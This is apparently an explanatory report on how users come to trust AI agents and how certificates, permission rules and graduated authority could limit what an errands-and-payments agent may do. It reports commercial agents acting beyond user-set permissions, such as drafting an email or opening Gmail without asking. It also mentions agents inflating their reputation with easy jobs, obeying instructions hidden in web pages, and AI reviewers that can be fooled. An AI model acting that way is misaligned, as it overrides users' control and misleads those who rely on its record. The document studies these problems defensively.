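People can also come to trust equally accurate systems differently. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people played the role of either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator looking for images harmful to children. Each person watched an AI system classify 14 images. In most groups, the system made exactly one mistake, a false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. The mistake was either severe or mild, according to ratings by a separate group of 117 people. Other groups saw no mistakes.

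Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 2.72 when the system ended with a severe mistake and 3.35 when it ended with a mild one. The difference came mostly from the military role, where a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no mistake. A mild mistake there did not measurably lower trust. In the social media role, no difference between groups was statistically significant.

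Some participants forgave an early mistake once the system started getting everything right. One said it "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Others did not think a good record made up for a serious error. One of them wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

It makes sense to trust a system less after a severe mistake, because the loss in the rule for dropping approval is larger. It is harder to justify trusting it less because of when the mistake happened. One mistake in 14 is the same record whether it came first or last, unless the system changed in between. A late mistake by an agent might mean that the vendor's latest update made it worse, but participants had no reason to think this classifier had been updated.

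The sensitivity to order also lets vendors raise trust without improving the agent. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could arrange a system's outputs so that the last ones leave a good impression. For example, the vendor of an errands agent could put the harder jobs early in its introductory tour and finish with an easy one, such as setting a reminder.

These results are fairly fragile. The experiment had 16 groups of about 23 people each, and when the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant (*p* = .08). The paper reports that severity explains about 4 per cent of the relevant variation in trust, but its test statistic implies only about 1 per cent. A severe mistake at the end plausibly reduces trust most in a high-stakes role, but the size of this effect is uncertain.

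### The names of driver-assistance systems

In cars, a label can affect how closely people think they must supervise a machine. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers on five systems that control a car's speed and steering but need the driver to stay attentive. The survey gave them only the systems' names, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

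Of the drivers asked about Autopilot, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33 per cent or less for each of the other four systems. One of those four, Cadillac's Super Cruise, was the only system designed for hands-free driving, and then only on certain motorways. The name Autopilot therefore encouraged people to supervise the system too little, and people could not tell from the name Super Cruise that it needed less handling.

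Like a seal, a product name reaches users before they have any experience with the system and can suggest that it needs less supervision, although a name isn't an assurance claim. Driving with the system may not correct that belief. A driver who lets go of the wheel for an hour and arrives safely may think the trip confirmed it, even if the system would fail at the next badly marked roadworks. The survey recorded only beliefs, so it doesn't show how people drove.

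### How little a flawless record proves

Suppose an errands agent sends 1 per cent of payments to the wrong person, and that each payment carries the same independent risk. The chance of seeing *n* payments in a row without a mistake is

0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Payments | Chance that all are correct |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 30 | 74% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 299 | just under 5% |

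A user who has seen 30 perfect payments may feel sure that the agent is reliable, but an agent that fails on 1 per cent of payments would produce such a record about three times in four. Even a hundred perfect payments would not be surprising. The user needs 299 payments without a mistake to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more at the usual 95 per cent confidence, which takes almost ten months at one payment a day. If the vendor changes the underlying model in the meantime, the earlier payments may be weak evidence of how the new version performs.

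The bacteria experiment can't show what users would do in this situation, because its unreliable system made enough mistakes for people to notice. When failures are rare, the same calculation as before shows the certificate's influence fading much more slowly. Suppose a safe agent fails once in 1,000 payments and an unsafe one once in 100. Each correct payment then multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. It would take about 120 correct payments to match the certificate that three correct answers could outweigh in the earlier example.

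Even after months of use, a good certificate should therefore still influence how much autonomy a user gives an agent, while a few successful errands should barely matter. People who treat a week of errands like 20 classified images will give the errands too much weight, and may turn on payments for an uncertified agent because it has done well so far. Users misled by a worthless seal will also go a long time without seeing evidence that it is worthless.

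Other people's reviews help less than one might expect. If 1,000 people each use the faulty agent for 30 payments, it will make about 300 mistakes, but roughly 740 users won't experience any and could honestly describe it as perfect.

The calculation also assumes that every payment is equally risky, so it overstates how much users learn from experience. Agents may fail mainly on unusual jobs, such as a foreign invoice or a refund, and a long run of ordinary bills is little evidence of how they handle those. A user could also see thousands of correct payments from an agent that would follow an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page, simply because the agent hasn't yet visited such a page.

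### Mistakes that go unseen or can't be undone

Users learn only from the failures they notice. They will probably notice a wrong payment to a friend, but few would spot a small overcharge, a cheaper guesthouse the agent missed, or a private detail it passed to another company. If a user notices one mistake in five, an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time appears to fail 0.2 per cent of the time. The user would then need about 1,500 apparently perfect payments to rule out a true failure rate of 1 per cent, instead of the 299 that would be enough if they noticed every mistake.

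Granting more autonomy makes this worse. A user who reads each payment request can catch a mistake and learn from it before any money is sent. After a month without problems, the same user might turn approval off, and would then see a mistake only by checking the bank statement. The drifting cruise ship that Lee and See describe shows how long a failure can go unnoticed once people stop checking.

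A visible failure is strong evidence that the agent is unsafe. With the same two failure rates, one wrong payment cuts the odds that the agent is safe to a tenth of what they were. But the user gets this evidence only after the loss. For example, a user whose agent sends their landlord an insulting email can then turn off its email access, but the landlord has already read the message.

Overreliance matters more when the possible loss is larger. If a wrong payment costs £40, a failure rate of 1 per cent costs an average of 40 pence per payment. That may be a fair price for the time saved, and the user can afford to lose £40 while learning how reliable the agent is. If the agent pays a £3,000 deposit to the wrong account and the money can't be recovered, the same failure rate costs an average of £30 per payment and, more importantly, the first mistake may wipe out the user's savings.

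### After the disappointment

A person let down by one certified agent may also start to doubt other certificates. The web-seal experiment by Lins, Greulich and colleagues linked doubts about a seal to suspicion of the website's owner, and a product that fails after purchase could easily have the same effect. Someone whose "certified" agent pays the wrong plumber may conclude that the issuer was careless and that the vendor used the seal to persuade them to turn on payments.

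Whether this suspicion is fair depends on what the issuer promised. In the earlier market where every agent applied, 18 per cent of certified agents were unsafe, so some users would have got an unsafe one even if the issuer had made no error. After a single failure, users should trust that agent much less but the certificate only slightly less. If they reject all certificates because of one failure, they lose useful evidence and honest issuers lose the reputation they have earned.

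Explaining a mistake can limit the damage to trust. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), a paper on AI that translates computer code, describes an earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people distrusted an automated system more after seeing it make errors, unless they were told why it might make them. The explanations also increased trust and reliance when these were unwarranted. A vendor that blames a wrong payment on an unusual invoice may therefore persuade the user to keep letting the agent make payments, whether or not the vendor has fixed the fault.

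## Ways to match the autonomy granted to what was assured

When an agent's mistakes are too rare for a user to learn from quickly enough, the user has to set its permissions largely by what other people have checked. Someone then has to decide what a word like "certified" means for each permission. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but most have only been described or simulated, and the experiments with people did not involve setting an agent's permissions.

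### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues, who devised the five levels of autonomy, also propose a certificate that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. The agent's developer would apply to an independent body, in four steps:

1. The developer gives the body a working agent to test in private, together with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
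2. The body runs its own evaluations to check the agent's behaviour against the case.
3. If they match, it issues a certificate for that level. Otherwise the developer has to revise the agent or the case.
4. The certificate applies to one model, one set of prompts and tools, and one operating environment. If any of these changes, the developer applies again, though the body could review a minor change more quickly.

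A calendar agent that gained access to a payment service would therefore need a new certificate at once, however recently it had passed.

The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, but it covers much less. A family booking a guesthouse through an agent with a level 3 certificate could expect it to consult them about price and location, but they would learn nothing from the certificate about whether it chooses good guesthouses. Feng and colleagues suggest that an autonomy case could support a safety case, since an agent that reliably consults its user may be safer in some high-stakes settings.

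A proposed "assisted evaluation" would measure an agent's level by how much help it needs to pass a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and if it reaches the pass mark it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then feedback in the round after that, and so on until the agent passes. Finding that an agent belongs at level 1 would take five rounds, so the evaluator can save money by starting from a guess at its level.

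This procedure could give a reckless agent a low level. An agent that never asks for help and often pays the wrong person would fail the first round. It might pass only once the standby user was doing much of the work, which would place it near the bottom of the scale. In actual use, it would still pay people without asking, so the certifying body would also have to test whether the agent stops for approval when it should. The working paper presents the certificates and the evaluation as early ideas and reports no trial of either.

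### Permissions tied to a certificate's scope

A certificate for each kind of action would be more useful to the errands user than a single level. Suppose an issuer has tested version 5 of the agent, running on one named language model with a calendar and a payment service. The tests covered events in the user's own calendar, invitations to other people, and payments of up to £50 to payees the user had already saved. The certificate lasts a year. Three rules can turn it into permissions:

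1. The agent acts without approval if the certificate covers the action and the user can undo it.
2. The agent asks before doing anything else.
3. If the model or the tools change, or the certificate expires, the agent goes back to asking about everything.

| Action | Covered? | Can the user undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an appointment in the user's own calendar | Yes | Yes | Automatic |
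| Schedule £50 for tomorrow to a saved plumber | Yes | Yes, until the money leaves | Automatic |
| Send the same plumber £50 instantly | Yes | No | Ask |
| Invite the landlord to a meeting | Yes | No, the landlord may already have read it | Ask |
| Edit a calendar the family shares | No | Yes | Ask |
| Pay a £300 deposit to a new guesthouse | No | No | Ask |

The first rule needs both conditions because testing raises the probability that the agent is safe, while being able to undo an action reduces the loss if it isn't. In the earlier market where every vendor applied, a certified agent was 82 per cent likely to be safe. If an automatic payment saves £10 worth of time and a wrong one costs £50, the threshold for dropping approval is 50/60, or 83 per cent, so the certificate is not quite enough for instant transfers. If the user notices half of all wrong payments in time to cancel them, the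 average loss falls to £25 and the threshold to 25/35, or 71 per cent, which the certified agent meets. For a kind of payment that the issuer never tested, the user may have only the original estimate of 60 per cent, which is still too low.

A monthly limit would also be sensible, since twenty scheduled payments of £50 could cost £1,000 before the user looked at the account.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, likewise argues that irreversible tasks need stricter control. It counts sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible. The students who tried OpenClaw made much the same distinction.

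The third rule is the hardest to follow. If the vendor updates the agent every month and the issuer takes two weeks to test each version, the user will spend about half the year approving everything. Anthropic's test suggested that people catch fewer dangerous requests after many prompts. The vendor could keep the certified version available until the new one passes, but this would also delay security fixes. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster review for minor changes, which would help if the issuer could tell which changes were minor. This is difficult with language models because a small change to a prompt can alter behaviour in seemingly unrelated tasks.

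### What permission systems already enforce

Software can already enforce parts of this scheme. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Some offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never". Others accept rules in ordinary language or let users write their own code. One system, MiniScope, calculates the smallest set of privileges a task needs.

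Twelve of the 21 enforce their rules deterministically. They either use ordinary code, which always gives the same answer to the same request, or ask the user to decide. Most of the others rely at least partly on AI, for example by having a second model judge whether an action breaks the rules. An attacker may be able to fool that model too. Ordinary code is the better choice for a £50 limit, because comparing two numbers requires no judgement.

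Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement. No system in their survey fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. The third rule for the errands agent depends on this ability. None of the survey's categories for how a system arrives at its rules involves a certificate, so someone would still have to build the link between certificates and rules.

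The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

| Agent | Control offered | Problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, chat | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Asks for access, for example to a folder | The user could not withdraw access within the app once a session had it |
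| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asks before every action that needs permission | The user could not approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Asks by default, with an optional AI reviewer | The reviewer applied to every tool in a session or to none |

An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had chosen a setting called "Needs approval" and could reasonably expect the agent to ask. Instead, Claude used an AI reviewer to decide that the request already implied consent, which the user could have prevented only by blocking the tool altogether. This is an expectation gap about a permission rather than a certificate.

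As Michael and Roesner describe them, none of these agents could enforce the whole table for the calendar and payments agent. ChatGPT's chat mode could handle the rows marked "Ask" but not those marked "Automatic", and Codex's reviewer could not cover the calendar while leaving out payments. The researchers could not see the code, so they inferred the rules from what the agents did. Vendors also change these products quickly, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's default.

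### Authority that changes with the evidence

A certificate records what an issuer found at one time, but an agent keeps producing new evidence as it works. Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority," in which an agent with little or no record works under spending caps and mandatory oversight, and one with a strong reputation works with little intervention. They define reputation as a public, verifiable history of past work and trust as each user's private threshold, so a well-regarded agent could still fall short of what one user requires for a risky task.

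Permissions in this framework depend on the stakes. For routine, reversible tasks, an agent could hold a standing permission if it had a current safety certificate or a good enough reputation. For high-stakes tasks, it would get access only when needed and only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that passed part of a job to another agent could hand over only the access needed for that part. If an agent's reputation fell suddenly or a monitor detected suspicious behaviour, the system would immediately cancel that agent's permissions, including any it had passed on.

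Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. They propose replacing a single reputation score with separate credentials for particular skills. A hundred correct £5 payments would then not qualify an errands agent to pay a £3,000 deposit. The framework is conceptual and doesn't specify how much evidence an agent should need for a given level of authority.

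Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study one exact rule for this. At regular intervals, a system estimates three quantities between 0 and 1: trust in the agent (*T*), the stability of its operation (*S*) and the risk of the situation (*R*). It combines them into a readiness score,

*g* = 0.5*T* + 0.3*S* − 0.2*R*.

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. Authority rises slowly and can fall at once:

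- If the score drops by more than 0.10 between two readings, the agent falls immediately to the level that matches the new score, unless it is already at or below that level.
- If the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level for three readings in a row, the agent moves up one level.
- In every other case the level stays the same.

With *T* and *S* at 0.8 and *R* at 0.2, the score is 0.40 + 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.60, which corresponds to level 3. To reach level 4, the agent would need three consecutive scores of at least 0.70. If trust then fell to 0.5, stability fell to 0.6 and risk rose to 0.7, the score would be 0.29. If the whole drop happened between two readings, the agent would go straight to level 1. If the score instead fell by 0.031 at each of ten readings, it would also end at 0.29, but the agent would stay at level 3 because no single drop would exceed 0.10.

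Shihab and colleagues tested the rule on 100 simulated histories. In each, conditions were stable for 40 intervals, poor for 20, and then gradually recovered. They compared the rule with a symmetric one, which requires three readings in a row to lower authority as well as to raise it. The table shows the average number of poor intervals, out of 20, in which an agent held more authority than its score supported.

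| How conditions worsened | Slow up, fast down | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The fast-down rule works very well when an agent fails suddenly, but it works badly when the agent deteriorates slowly. An errands agent could easily deteriorate slowly, for instance as the websites it uses change one after another. Shihab and colleagues suggest a second trigger that lowers authority whenever the score is too low, regardless of how it got there, but they have not tested it.

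The rule also makes an agent's level a poor guide to its present condition. In an earlier analysis that the paper summarises, two agents with identical readings ended at levels 0 and 3 because their histories differed. A user who saw only the levels would probably think one agent was much safer than the other.

The study involved no people or real agents. The levels carried no actual permissions, and the simulation supplied the values of trust, stability and risk. In practice, someone would have to estimate these values from the agent's work, which is difficult when failures are rare. If each reading reflected a single payment, an agent that fails on 1 per cent of payments would produce three good readings in a row 97 per cent of the time.

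### Telling users where an agent is weak

When people choose an agent's permissions themselves, they need to know which tasks it handles well. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of research, reports that people systematically lack the knowledge of their own and the AI's abilities that they need to delegate well. It also reports that language models rarely express doubt unless prompted and tend to be overconfident when asked how confident they are. It cites experiments that link these signals to greater reliance and more mistakes.

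Displaying how uncertain the system is about each answer may not be a sufficient remedy. *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn, 2025) compared such displays with guidance about the AI's capabilities in a preregistered study. The guidance improved people's self-reliance, roughly their ability to keep to their own judgement when it is better than the AI's, but uncertainty displays alone did not. A possible reason, suggested by the title, is that someone who learns that the AI is unsure about a case may be just as unsure, and still has to decide what to do. If they also know which kinds of case the AI tends to get wrong, they have a reason to prefer one answer over the other.

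An inaccurate display of uncertainty can make things worse. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an exploratory study, 210 people did a puzzle task with an AI worker. Signals of doubt influenced how confident the worker seemed and what people decided, but they were useful only when they appeared in the right places. The researchers also examined the model's own estimate of its uncertainty as the signal and found that it could do more harm than good. In *Uncertainty highlighting*, an example from its design guidelines, Microsoft similarly warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a product's users.

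On the errands agent, guidance could appear next to the payment switch:

> This agent was tested in April on payments in pounds to people you have saved, but not on refunds, foreign invoices or new payees. It often misreads invoices that show two totals, so you will need to check those yourself.

The first two sentences state what the certificate covers and what it leaves out. The third is capability guidance, which only someone who has examined the agent's mistakes can write. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, people could use such guidance to judge the AI's output. But once the payment switch is on, the agent may pay an invoice before the user has seen it, so guidance about payments has to reach the user before they set the permission.

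*The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), a paper on when to authorise the use of AI in sensitive fields, proposes a standard way to report such limits. Developers would publish a six-component "Verification Coverage" report alongside a system's capability scores. Under the proposal, verification would apply to a particular domain and be independently checkable, monitored, accountable, contestable and revocable. The paper combines the components by a minimum rule, so a strong result on one presumably can't make up for a weak result on another. Some overall grades do allow this, like the label that gave an A to an image model with low power use but mediocre accuracy.

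This guidance could fail because people don't read it, and vendors have little reason to make it prominent. A notice that an agent misreads invoices may lead users to keep payments switched off, or to choose a rival whose vendor discloses no such limits. An issuer could give vendors a reason to show the notice by making it a condition of displaying its seal. Knowing an agent's limits also doesn't guarantee a good decision about how much to delegate, as Erlei and colleagues' experimental market showed.

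### The objection from accountability

All of these proposals depend on somebody verifying a claim about an AI system. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that verification can itself weaken accountability. They examine cryptographic and statistical methods that let outsiders check specific claims when a developer won't give them full access to its system, often citing trade secrecy, privacy or security. These methods require researchers to turn a messy governance problem into something a computer can check. Paris and colleagues argue that researchers do this using shared, unexamined assumptions, and that the resulting methods contain systematic fallacies. Dishonest developers can exploit these fallacies, and people end up trusting a process they shouldn't.

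An invented example shows how this could happen with an agent. A vendor publishes a cryptographic proof that its agent handled 99 per cent of 10,000 test payments correctly, without revealing the agent or the payments. The proof is sound, but the vendor chose the payments, and nearly all of them were ordinary bills to familiar payees. When a user complains that the agent has paid a forged invoice, the vendor points to the proof. Without it, the user or a regulator might have demanded to see the test. The proof shows only that the score is correct, but the vendor can use it to avoid questions about whether the test was any good.

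Supporters of verification reply that the alternative is often worse. In May 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Center for AI Safety held a *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* on ways for third parties to check the safety and security of AI systems. Several of the methods on its list, such as zero-knowledge proofs, let developers prove something about a system while keeping the system secret. If a vendor will never hand over its model, an outsider who rejects every such method may have to take the vendor's word for everything. This is a reasonable defence of having the tools, but it doesn't help the user with the forged invoice, because the claim in that case was true but about the wrong thing.

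A better reply is to verify claims that closely match what people need to know. The 99 per cent figure stands in for "safe with money", and the vendor can exploit the difference between the two. A proof that a program blocks every payment above £50 is about the limit itself. Michael and Roesner similarly argue for proving that the code enforcing permissions is correct, since it is only a small part of any agent. None of the 21 systems they surveyed has such a proof, although 11 state their rules with some formality.

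Paris and colleagues want researchers from several disciplines to develop more rigorous verification processes, some of them non-technical. For the errands agent, one non-technical process could be a right to challenge its certificate. The issuer would have to investigate each complaint and could withdraw the certificate. Even a proof that the program enforces a spending limit can't replace this process, because someone independent still has to examine the whole product for ways to pay that bypass the verified program.
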